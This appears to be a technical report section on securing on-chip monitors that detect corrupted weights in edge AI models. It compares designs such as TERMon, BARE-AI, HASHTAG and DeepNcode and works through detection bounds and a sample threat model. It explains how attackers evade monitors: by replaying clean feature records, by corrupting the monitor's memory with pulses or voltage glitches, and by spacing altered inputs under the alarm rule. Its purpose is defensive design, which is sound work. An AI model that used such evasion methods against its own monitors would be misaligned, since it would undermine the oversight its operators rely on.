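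Sateesan and Dushku plan to move feature extraction into dedicated logic, and the circuit's interface already allows for it. To avoid passing the activations through software, that logic would have to read them directly from the hardware that computes them.

A fault inside the circuit could also stop TERMon from detecting attacks, though most single bit flips in its stored patterns probably wouldn't. If a flip makes the circuit ignore one threshold, the accepted range usually widens only as far as the next threshold. If a flip reverses a required bit in a class's pattern, normal inferences of that class fail the test, and the many resulting flags reveal the fault.

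An alarm output stuck at "off" is more serious, because it looks the same as a healthy model. The device could test for this by regularly sending the monitor features that should trigger an alarm. At ten images a second, a working TERMon would also falsely flag about 370 healthy inferences an hour, so on a varied scene an hour without any flags would suggest a fault.

### BARE-AI's case for a monitor on the chip

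*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much fuller argument for trusting its monitor, which detects flipped bits in a model's weights. Counters inside the accelerator, the circuit that runs the network, record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share close to zero. A small neural network called PULSE then classifies these statistics as clean or tampered. Unlike TERMon's prototype, BARE-AI doesn't depend on software to report them.

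Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attacker who can flip bits in the weights can't do the same to the monitor, because the two use different kinds of memory. The weights take up tens to hundreds of megabytes, so they have to be stored in off-chip DRAM, where Rowhammer works. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, which it keeps in on-chip SRAM and registers. Rowhammer doesn't affect these types of memory, and ordinary programs have no address for the monitor's data.

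The monitor's small size also makes it cheap to protect. Rahaman and colleagues suggest several measures:

- An error-correcting code could add eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It would repair one flipped bit per word and detect two, at a cost of a few hundred bytes.
- Three copies of PULSE could vote on each result. The two extra copies would take up 0.086 mm², just under 4% of the area of the smallest accelerator they consider.
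- The device could regularly compare PULSE's parameters with a digest, a short fingerprint of the correct values, held in permanent on-chip storage such as fuses.

Protecting the weights in the same way would cost far more, because there are so many of them.

This argument is convincing for a large model and an attacker who relies on Rowhammer, but weaker for the small models common at the edge. An INT8 version of TERMon's test network could fit entirely on the chip. The model and the monitor might then use the same kind of memory, and the difference that protects the monitor would disappear. Rahaman and colleagues themselves mention on-chip SRAM as a possible location for weights.

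BARE-AI also tries to repair the model, which adds to what it has to trust. It finds the layers whose statistics have changed most and resets any extreme weights in them to the layer's normal average. This requires a stored mean and standard deviation for each layer's weights. An attacker who changed those numbers could make the repair damage healthy weights.

### Pulses and voltage glitches

Besides Rowhammer, BARE-AI's survey of attacks lists electromagnetic pulses, lasers, and glitches in a chip's voltage or clock signal as realistic ways to corrupt weights. Rahaman and colleagues' argument for trusting the monitor doesn't cover these other attacks. They assume that the attacker can't probe or modify the chip and can't directly read or write the monitor's data, but someone who sends a pulse from a coil held near the chip may not need to do any of that.

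This attacker can corrupt on-chip memory. The pulses that Breier and colleagues aimed at an SRAM chip overwrote whole stretches of memory, and a code that repairs one bit per word can't restore an overwritten word. Three neighbouring copies of PULSE could also fail together. The digest is more promising because it is stored in fuses, which a pulse is less likely to change, but it can protect only values that should stay the same, such as PULSE's parameters, and not counters that change with every inference.

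Voltage attacks could be just as serious. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues cite research in which attackers aimed voltage faults at selected regions of a chip. They also cite an attack that lowered the voltage until the chip entered a sleep mode that preserved its data but switched off its internal sensors. A monitor that shares a power supply with the model could be vulnerable to similar attacks.

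Disabling BARE-AI might not be easy. A pulse or glitch strong enough to damage the monitor might also crash the device, and somebody would probably notice. But Rahaman and colleagues didn't test this. Their threat model should either exclude these attacks on the monitor or explain how the monitor withstands them.

### BARE-AI's results against informed attackers

Rahaman and colleagues tested attackers who know which statistics BARE-AI records. These attackers choose their bit flips and inputs to keep the statistics close to normal.

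| Model | Detection accuracy | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 5.1% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 93.8% | 5.8% |

These are good results, and TERMon has no comparable test. BARE-AI also detected more than 95% of targeted attacks on 8-bit versions of three vision models.

But the informed-attack results don't show how well the chip itself would work. Rahaman and colleagues imitated the counters in software on a graphics card and analysed the readings with a combination of three larger classifiers. They designed a simplified network for the chip, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, but don't report its accuracy.

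They also don't give a false-positive rate for these tests. If clean and attacked cases were equally common, the figures would imply a rate of 6% to 7%. In a separate test with one to eight random flips, the false-positive rate was 2.9% to 4.2%, compared with TERMon's budget of 1%.

The strength of the informed attacks is also unclear. The results don't include the accuracy of the attacked models, so an attack may have avoided detection only by doing little damage. And BARE-AI sets its thresholds separately for each device, so an attacker who knows the statistics may still not know the exact thresholds. Such an attacker seems closer to Carlini and Wagner's "limited knowledge" case than to their "perfect knowledge" case.

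The repair results are hard to interpret. In one set of tests, an attack reduces an FP32 ResNet-18 to 29.3% accuracy and the repair raises it to 46.9%. Another set starts from the same 29.3% but lists a recovery accuracy of 94.1%, higher than the undamaged model's 93.1%.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge three limits on the monitor's security. Attackers who take over the trusted firmware, the low-level software that configures the monitor, can change the monitor's settings. A hardware trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, could bypass any monitor on the chip. The threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip and probe its wires.

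A monitor can also miss an attack even when it is intact. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper that Rahaman co-wrote, describes a trojan in the software that runs a neural network. In that paper, a classifier trained to recognise the trojan from similar counter readings did no better than chance. The trojan changes the overall computation very little, so it may barely affect the readings. BARE-AI's threat model mentions such trojans as a possible source of corrupted weights, but BARE-AI's results on bit flips are not evidence that it would detect one.

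### What other designs assume

RADAR and HASHTAG both compare the weights in use with short stored references. RADAR uses a keyed checksum. In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) use a hash of each of the layers they consider most vulnerable.

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) makes the weights harder to change. It stores each weight as a longer bit pattern, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least three bits. In its shortest code for 4-bit weights, a change that used to take one flip of the top bit takes seven flips. Across the attacks tested, an attacker would need about 7 times as many flips for 4-bit models and 12 times as many for 8-bit models. The encoded weights take up 50% to 125% more memory.

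*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a second chip on the main AI chip. The second chip would watch the main chip's inputs, outputs and activity, and it could run backup models that take over during an attack.

| Design | What the attacker can do | What has to stay intact | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Flip chosen weight bits in DRAM | Signatures in on-chip SRAM, the secret key and grouping, and the core of the operating system | Rowhammer may reach the operating system |
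| HASHTAG | Flip any weight bits in DRAM, knowing the hash function and the layers it covers | The secret hashes and the secret order of the weights | Some devices may have to keep the hashes in DRAM |
| DeepNcode | Flip any bit in data memory | The program that decodes the weights | Faults can disrupt the program while it runs |
| Malware detection with performance counters | Disguise a program's behaviour | The counters and the classifier's logic | One fault can remove most of the detection |
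| 3D Guard-Layer | Many kinds of attack on the main system | The second chip, the main chip's sensors and a link to the cloud | No threat model for the second chip |

Velčický and colleagues argue that an attacker could defeat RADAR with one more fault, by changing the stored signature as well as the weight. The objection is fair if the attacker has a laser, but RADAR is designed for Rowhammer, which can't reach signatures in on-chip SRAM.

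DeepNcode has a similar problem. Velčický and colleagues present it as a defence against any kind of fault injection, including lasers and electromagnetic pulses, as long as nobody tampers with the decoding program. They consider this assumption reasonable because devices typically keep programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer can't affect. But flash storage doesn't protect the processor that runs the program. Their survey of attacks includes faults that make a processor skip instructions, and a skipped instruction could disrupt the decoding.

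Whether the assumption about flash holds also depends on the device. Many microcontrollers run programs directly from flash, but they usually have no DRAM for Rowhammer to attack. Phones and larger computers normally copy programs into DRAM before running them, and Chen and colleagues showed that Rowhammer can corrupt a model's program code there.

DeepNcode's security also depends on how often the device decodes the weights. To save time, Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding them only once every 1,000 inferences, which take about 0.8 seconds on their desktop computer. They assume that Rowhammer flips 0.31 bits a second, so an attacker would rarely flip even one bit in that time. A camera that classifies ten images a second would take 100 seconds, and at the same rate about 31 bits would flip. If the decoded weights stay in DRAM between decodings, the code doesn't protect them. An average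 of 15 to 19 flips was enough to ruin the smallest unprotected network in the study. Limiting the time between decodings would be safer than limiting the number of inferences.

HASHTAG's hashes belong in on-chip SRAM, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that they would also be hard to hit in DRAM because they take up less than 5 KB. Their small size protects them better against accidental flips than against an attacker who can influence where the device stores them. That attacker needs the hashes to land on a page with a weak memory cell, and if one cell in 100 million is weak, about 86 pages in 1 GiB have one. Even then, a random flip in a hash would normally cause a false alarm, and it would hide an attack only if the changed hash matched the corrupted weights.

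The 3D Guard-Layer is still a proposal. Kurshan and colleagues estimate that it would add between 3.75% and almost 60% to manufacturing costs, with the highest percentage for the cheapest systems, but they don't test it against any attacks. The second chip would rely on power, temperature and activity sensors on the chip it checks. It would also learn about new attacks from cloud systems, which attackers could use as another route into the device. Because the second chip could take over the main model's decisions, an attacker who controlled it could control the device.

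### Testing an exclusion

An exclusion is hard to defend if the attacker can reach the excluded part with abilities that the threat model grants. Listing everything else that each of those abilities can affect will help find such cases. If the list includes an excluded part, the threat model needs to include a reason why the attacker would be unable or unwilling to attack it.

Such an exclusion can fail when a threat model allows a program to flip bits in a graphics card's memory but excludes attacks on the host computer. In the *GPUBreach* attack, these flips lead to control of the host, even though the host has its own processor and memory. The attacker could then change a monitor running on the host, along with its thresholds and logs, and would no longer need to corrupt the weights.

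Error correction on the card might have justified the exclusion until *GPUThor* described an attack that works despite it. The reason for an exclusion can therefore become outdated even if the device doesn't change. Both papers are about graphics cards, so they don't show that a small camera has the same weakness. However, a vehicle computer that runs several companies' software on shared hardware should be checked for it.

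RADAR's threat model has a similar gap. Li and colleagues allow the attacker to use Rowhammer but assume that the kernel, the core of the operating system, stays intact. They point out that an attacker who could corrupt the kernel could break the whole system. For this they cite 2015 work by Seaborn and Dullien at Google's Project Zero, who used Rowhammer to gain kernel privileges. The assumption may still hold on a well-protected device, but it needs evidence.

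Here is the same test for three of the other designs:

| Ability granted | Excluded or trusted part | Can the attacker reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| TERMon: Rowhammer on the weights | Activations, program code and feature extraction | Yes, if they share DRAM with the weights |
| TERMon: physical faults in the weights | Registers, arithmetic and control flow | Probably, if a pulse or glitch affects the whole chip |
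| TERMon: a pattern in front of the camera | The monitor and its thresholds | No |
| BARE-AI: Rowhammer on the weights | The monitor's data on the chip | Not directly |
| BARE-AI: Rowhammer on the weights | The firmware that configures the monitor | Possibly, if the firmware runs from DRAM |
| DeepNcode: flips anywhere in data memory | The decoding program | Only if the program runs from DRAM |

TERMon's prototype fails the first of these tests. Its processor stores the weights, the program and the activations in DRAM, its main memory, so an attacker who can flip bits in the weights may also be able to flip bits in the code that computes the features. Some of those flips would crash the program or produce strange features, which someone might notice, but others could hide the damage.

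A designer can respond to a failed test in three ways. They can move the vulnerable part out of reach, for example by computing the features in separate hardware. They can add a check, such as a hash of the program code as well as the weights. Or they can narrow the claim, which for TERMon's prototype would mean claiming only that it detects harmful changes to the weights when the attack or fault leaves the rest of the system intact.

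## Working out what the monitor can promise

Once the maker has listed the attackers, trusted parts and exclusions, it can work out what the monitor will catch, how fast, and with how many false alarms. The trust boundary comes first because it sets a limit that no choice of features or thresholds can overcome.

### A clean record for a damaged model

A monitor receives a record of each inference, and its verdict depends on that record alone. TERMon's record consists of eight numbers and a predicted class.

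Suppose an attacker controls the record. They save the records of ordinary inferences for a day, damage the model, and then send the monitor saved records instead of new ones. The monitor's input has the same distribution as on a healthy device, so the monitor flags inferences at the same rate as on a healthy device. For TERMon that rate is 1.03%, whether the model has lost one point of accuracy or is guessing at random.

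The attacker could also send the same clean record every time and cause no flags, but an operator might notice their absence. Replaying real records would still produce the usual few false positives. A monitor that stored every old record could detect an exact repeat, but the attacker could avoid this by changing the last digit of each number.

The argument assumes that the monitor's verdict depends only on the record and that the attacker can make the record look normal. The first assumption holds for every monitor, so a designer can only try to make the second one false. Sateesan and Dushku rule out the second by assumption, because they exclude attackers who tamper with the features.

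### The total variation bound

Most attackers have less control than this. A corrupted weight changes the features in ways the attacker may not be able to hide. A general bound covers these cases too:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the distribution of records from normal inferences, *P*<sub>1</sub> is their distribution during the attack, and the detection rate is the share of attacked inferences that the monitor flags. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of records *A*:

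$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \max_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r |P_1(r) - P_0(r)|$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no records in common. Any monitor amounts to a set *A* of records that it flags, so its detection rate is *P*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *P*<sub>0</sub>(*A*). The gap between these rates can't exceed the largest gap for any set, which is the total variation distance. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, give this bound in a study of programs that AI agents write. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which is about spotting AI-written text, states it for detectors that flag with some probability, so randomizing the verdicts doesn't get around it.

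Here is an invented monitor that receives only three kinds of record:

| Record | Normal inferences | Attacked inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% |
| Unusual | 9% | 20% |
| Extreme | 1% | 20% |

The distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.11 + 0.19) = 0.30, so at a false-positive rate of 1% no rule can detect more than 31% of attacked inferences. The best rule at that rate flags the extreme records and detects 20%. A rule that also flags the unusual records detects 40% at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is the limit at that rate.

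For the replay attack the distance is zero. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags at most 1% of the attacked inferences.

The limit can be far above what a real monitor achieves. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) describes how the total variation distance (TV) caps the whole ROC curve, so AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. TERMon's entropy feature had an AUROC of 0.836 on the house numbers, so the distance there must be at least 0.43. The bound would then allow about 44% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, but the entropy threshold detected only 2.8%. A maker can use the bound to rule out a promise, but needs to test the monitor to support a promise that the bound allows.

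A monitor can raise its detection limit only by receiving data that differs under attack. Cao and colleagues kept a set of game-playing programs fixed and gave their runtime checks more of the recorded data. The checks missed 51% of failures with one randomly chosen statistic added, but only 3.6% with 32 added. More data doesn't always help this much. Expanding TERMon's reference detector to 232 features barely improved its detection of house numbers.

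Watching many inferences also helps, but only if the total variation (TV) distance is above zero. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that reliable detection needs a number of independent samples proportional to 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the number needed.

### Replay attacks on control systems

Control engineers have studied the same problem. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, Sinopoli describes an attacker who hijacks a plant's sensors, records their readings for a while, then replays them while interfering with the plant. He compares this to intruders who replay security videos.

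Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the conditions under which it works. Their controller predicts each sensor reading, and a detector adds up the squared prediction errors over a short window and raises an alarm if the total is too large. The attacker can read and replace every reading and can inject a harmful input, but doesn't need to know how the plant works. The outcome depends on one matrix:

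$$\mathcal{A} = (A + BL)(I - KC)$$

*A* describes how the plant evolves by itself, *B* how control inputs affect it, and *C* what the sensors measure. *L* and *K* are settings of the controller and its estimator, respectively. When the replay starts, the controller's estimate of the plant doesn't match the recording, and each step multiplies the mismatch by this matrix. If the matrix is stable, the mismatch shrinks toward zero and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. If it is unstable, the mismatch grows until detection is certain. In one dimension, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the mismatch to about a thousandth of its original size in ten steps, while a factor of 1.1 increases it to about 2.6 times its original size.

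So a monitor that remembers earlier inferences can detect some replays. TERMon's range check treats each inference separately, so a replay would work against it from the first record.

### Secret and random checks

To detect a replay, the monitor should check for something the attacker can't have recorded. In control systems, this is a watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands. A recording shows the plant's response to an old signal instead of the current one. Liu and colleagues prove that the watermark raises the detector's average score during a replay. It also makes the plant run slightly worse. Both effects are proportional to the signal's variance, so doubling the increase in the score also doubles the loss of performance.

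*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cameras. In the simulated task, a robot arm must reach a target without hitting a person's arm, and each movement command includes a small secret nudge. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the camera image should change in response to each command. The paper shows that, approximately, replaying old images leaves the average prediction error unchanged but increases its spread.

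The secret makes the distance in the bound greater than zero. Suppose a single error has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the replay doubles the variance. The distance between the two distributions is then about 0.17. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would detect only about 7% of replayed readings, but a few hundred readings would provide plenty of evidence of a replay.

A monitor that depends on a secret can give a very strong guarantee as long as the secret is kept. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) proves that a replay has zero probability of going undetected when the computer running the controller doesn't know the frequencies of the test signals in its input.

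A fixed camera could flash an infrared lamp at random moments and look for the flash in the image. This would help against an attacker who feeds it old video, but not against one who controls the software that computes the monitor's record, because that software receives the live image, including the flash. A surprise test image wouldn't work against the second attacker either, because they could run the test on a clean copy of the model and use the damaged copy for real decisions.

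Secret checks are therefore worth having, but they change what the monitor must trust without removing the need for trust. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't observe the nudge and that readings from the robot's own position and velocity sensors can be trusted. A threat model should list both kinds of trust assumption.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, describes a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permissions. For others to rely on it, the mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson rejected one operating system of the time partly because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

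Here are the same requirements applied to TERMon's prototype:

| Requirement | Decision circuit | Software that computes the features |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Assumed | Assumed, although it shares a processor with the model |
| Always runs | Only when features arrive | Only if the inference program calls it |
| Small enough to test completely | Yes, 2,335 small logic blocks without the bus interface | Depends on the other software on the processor |

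The circuit is admirably small, but the verdict also depends on the software, so both columns have to pass.

Unlike a reference monitor, which blocks a forbidden action before it happens by applying an exact rule, TERMon assesses an inference afterwards by applying a statistical one. Anderson also assumed that the hardware works properly or tolerates faults, and thought hardware failures had little effect on security apart from isolated incidents. Attackers can break that assumption with Rowhammer or electromagnetic pulses, so a monitor for edge AI has to meet Anderson's three requirements even while someone may be causing the hardware to fail.

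### What a hash promises and what a range promises

If its trusted parts hold, an integrity check can make a sharper promise than a behavioural one. Javaheripi and Koushanfar derive one for HASHTAG, which reduces each protected layer to a single byte. The hash starts from a secret ordering of the weights *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a table *T* that shuffles the numbers from 0 to 255:

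$$h_i = T(h_{i-1} \oplus x_i)$$

The operation ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. Both operations are reversible, so different values stay different. If an attacker changes one weight, the hash differs from that point to the end, so the check always catches the change.

If the attacker changes several weights in a layer, the last change can accidentally undo the effect of the earlier ones. Only one of its 256 possible values does so, which gives a chance of 1/256, or about 0.4%. With several changes in each of *n* protected layers, the detection rate is

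$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^n$$

or 99.6% for one layer and 99.998% for two. (Javaheripi and Koushanfar print the second term alone as their lower bound on detection, but it is the chance of a miss.)

The bound assumes that the attacker doesn't know the ordering and targets layers that HASHTAG covers. The second assumption matters more in practice. On MobileNetV2, hashing three layers caught 96.2% of attacks, and hashing five caught all of them.

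| | HASHTAG | TERMon |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Changed weights in protected layers | Features outside their normal ranges |
| Harm needed for detection | None | Enough to move a feature out of range |
| Chance of a miss | 0 for one changed weight in a layer, 1/256 for more | 33.5% per inference for the harmful model it flagged least |
| Does checking again help? | Only with a new ordering | Yes, if the next inference is different enough |
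| False positives | None while the weights and stored hashes are intact | 1.03% of normal inferences |

TERMon detects damage when it harms the model's behaviour, at least for damage as large as in its tests. A hash check detects changes to the weights whether or not they do harm. This helps against a dormant backdoor but is a nuisance when a harmless bit flip would stop a satellite. The hash is the better choice for weights where the model can be reloaded quickly. HASHTAG's check took at most 1.8 milliseconds on an embedded processor. A behavioural check is worth adding for damage outside the hashed weights, and it is the better trigger when every response is disruptive. A device can also run both and, if the hash changes but behaviour stays normal, reload the model when it is next idle.

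Integrity checks are also vulnerable to replay attacks. In tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) found that signature and hash checks rejected altered data files but accepted an old file that the publisher had signed. An attacker could restore an outdated model with a known weakness in the same way. The maker can prevent this by having the device record the newest version it has installed, but that record then becomes another part that must be trusted.

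### Combining flags

TERMon's alarm needs two flags in three inferences. If each inference has an independent chance *p* of a flag, the chance that a given group of three triggers the alarm is

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The first term covers the three ways to get exactly two flags and the second covers three flags.

For the harmful model that TERMon flagged least, *p* was 0.665, which gives *P* ≈ 0.74. Twelve inferences contain four separate groups of three, and the chance that none triggers the alarm is about 0.26<sup>4</sup>, or 0.5%. Counting overlapping groups lowers that chance further. At ten inferences a second, the alarm therefore has at least a 99% chance of going off within 1.2 seconds.

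For a healthy model, *p* is 0.0103 and *P* is about 0.00032. That looks tiny, but a new group of three ends with every inference. If the rule starts afresh after each alarm, the average number of inferences until a false alarm is

$$\frac{1 + p(2-p)}{p^2(2-p)} \approx 4{,}800$$

or about eight minutes. A camera running all day would give almost 180 false alarms, and its operator would soon stop listening.

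Sateesan and Dushku also calculate a stricter rule that needs four flags in six inferences.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm, at ten inferences a second | Chance of catching the least-flagged harmful model within 12 inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 10 seconds | Over 99.99% |
| Two of three | 8 minutes | At least 99% |
| Four of six | 10.6 days (9.2 million inferences) | 93.6% |

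For persistent damage, the stricter rule is worth the extra delay. Each separate group of six has a 68% chance of triggering the alarm, so the chance that five in a row all fail to trigger it is only 0.4%. Waiting three seconds instead of 1.2 therefore restores a detection probability above 99%.

Requiring several flagged images before raising an alarm is a worse trade-off against crafted inputs. Someone who knows the two-of-three rule can alter every third image without the altered images triggering an alarm, even if TERMon flags all of them. Under the four-of-six rule, they can alter every second image.

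### Frames that resemble one another

All of these figures assume that flags are independent from one input to the next. Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on CIFAR-10, whose images are unrelated, but successive frames from a camera may be almost identical.

Suppose that each scene lasts one second and produces ten near-identical frames, which TERMon flags either all together or not at all. If it flags 1.03% of scenes on a healthy device, both rules raise a false alarm about every 97 seconds, because ten flags in a row satisfy either one. The four-of-six rule no longer averages 10.6 days between false alarms.

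Detection also suffers when the scene doesn't change. If the monitor flags a damaged model on 66.5% of scenes and a parked van stays in view all night, there is about a one in three chance that no alarm comes until morning.

Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge the assumption and call for tests on normal recordings in their original order, with a stated time horizon and a policy for resetting the alarm. A designer could also count at most one flag per scene. This makes the flags more independent, but the count then covers twelve scenes instead of twelve inferences, which may take 1.2 seconds on a busy road or an hour in an empty corridor. Parameshwaran and colleagues choose the average time to a false alarm first and set their detector's threshold to match, which gives the operator a number that is easy to understand.

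### Detecting, correcting and responding

Detecting a failure and repairing it are separate abilities. Cao and colleagues tested them separately by running programs in changed environments and then calling the AI agent that had written each program. In one game, the agents repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm. In replays of longer deployments, a hypothetical perfect repairer recovered almost none of the lost performance when it had to wait for the programs' own checks to call it. The study used software agents rather than cameras, but a device that reloads its model only after an alarm must also detect a failure before it can recover.

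Some designs correct the weights without waiting. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) hide error-correcting information in the low-order bits of a network's less sensitive layers and use a secret key to scatter it. After 500 chosen bit flips, a ResNet-18 had 10.1% accuracy, and the correction restored it to 94.9%. Their main fault model assumes that errors hit the protected layers but not the layers that carry the correcting information, so the carrying layers must also be trusted. The limit on how many flips can land in one group also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the key.

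Correcting the weights can hide an attack if the device doesn't log the correction. The weights would be right again, but the attacker would still be there and could try something else.

The response to a detected attack needs to be designed separately from the detector, and it shouldn't rely on anything the attacker has corrupted. When the confidence level of Parameshwaran and colleagues' detector stays high for long enough, a supervisor takes control from the camera-guided network and slows the arm to a stop using the robot's own velocity sensors. A threat model should add the response time to the detection delay, because harm continues until the response is complete.

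### A completed threat model

A hypothetical camera above a conveyor belt in a recycling plant classifies ten items a second into ten classes. One class is lithium batteries, which an air jet removes because they can catch fire in the shredder. An item takes ten seconds to travel from the camera to the shredder, and the belt stops two seconds after an alarm.

A separate accelerator chip runs the network from its own memory, computes TERMon's eight features and sends the results to the monitor and the belt controls. It fetches only the weights from the plant computer's DRAM, which other companies' programs also use.

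| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The correct label for every item |
| Attacker's goal | To make the sorting fail |
| Knowledge | Everything about the model and the monitor |
| Capability | A program with ordinary privileges that can flip up to 500 random bits in the FP32 weights, but can't choose which |
| Accidental faults | The same flips, caused by failing memory |
| Natural shift | Dirt on the lens; staff clean it daily, and the monitor promises nothing |
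| Trusted parts | Calibration images, accelerator and its program, monitor and its thresholds, alarm line, belt controls |
| Exclusions | Chosen bit flips, takeover of the operating system, pulses and voltage glitches, patterns stuck on items |
| Alarm rule | Four flags in six inferences |
| Response | Stop the belt, then reload the model from read-only storage |

Excluding an operating-system takeover from the threat model needs the most evidence, since attackers have used Rowhammer to achieve one before. The attacker's knowledge of the monitor matters little here because they can't choose which bits flip.

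Suppose that the maker repeats TERMon's weight test with many independent series of flips and gets the same rates, 1.03% for the healthy model and at least 66.5% for every model that loses 50 points of accuracy or more. Each image shows a new item, and recordings from the belt show flags no more clustered than chance would produce. The maker can then promise:

> The monitor's promise applies when a program on the plant computer flips up to 500 random bits in the stored weights and the accelerator, monitor, alarm line and belt controls stay intact. If the flips lower the model's accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, the monitor will raise an alarm within three seconds with at least 99% probability. A healthy camera will give a false alarm about once in 255 hours of running.

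The alarm takes three seconds and stopping the belt takes two, which leaves five seconds before the first missed battery would reach the shredder. But the promise covers only accuracy drops of 50 points or more. If all ten classes are equally common, damage that affects only batteries lowers accuracy by at most ten points, so the maker would need a separate test for it.

Now suppose that the maker saves money by computing the features in software on the shared plant computer, and the attacker can alter that software. They can replay clean features while the damaged model runs the belt. The monitor, its thresholds and its alarm rule are the same as before, but the sentence becomes:

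If a program on the plant computer damages the stored weights and also alters the software that computes the features, the monitor may miss the damage even though the monitor, alarm line and belt controls are intact. The chance of an alarm within three seconds may be only about three in a million, even if the damage leaves the model guessing. That is the same chance as on a healthy camera, which gives a false alarm about once in 255 hours of running.
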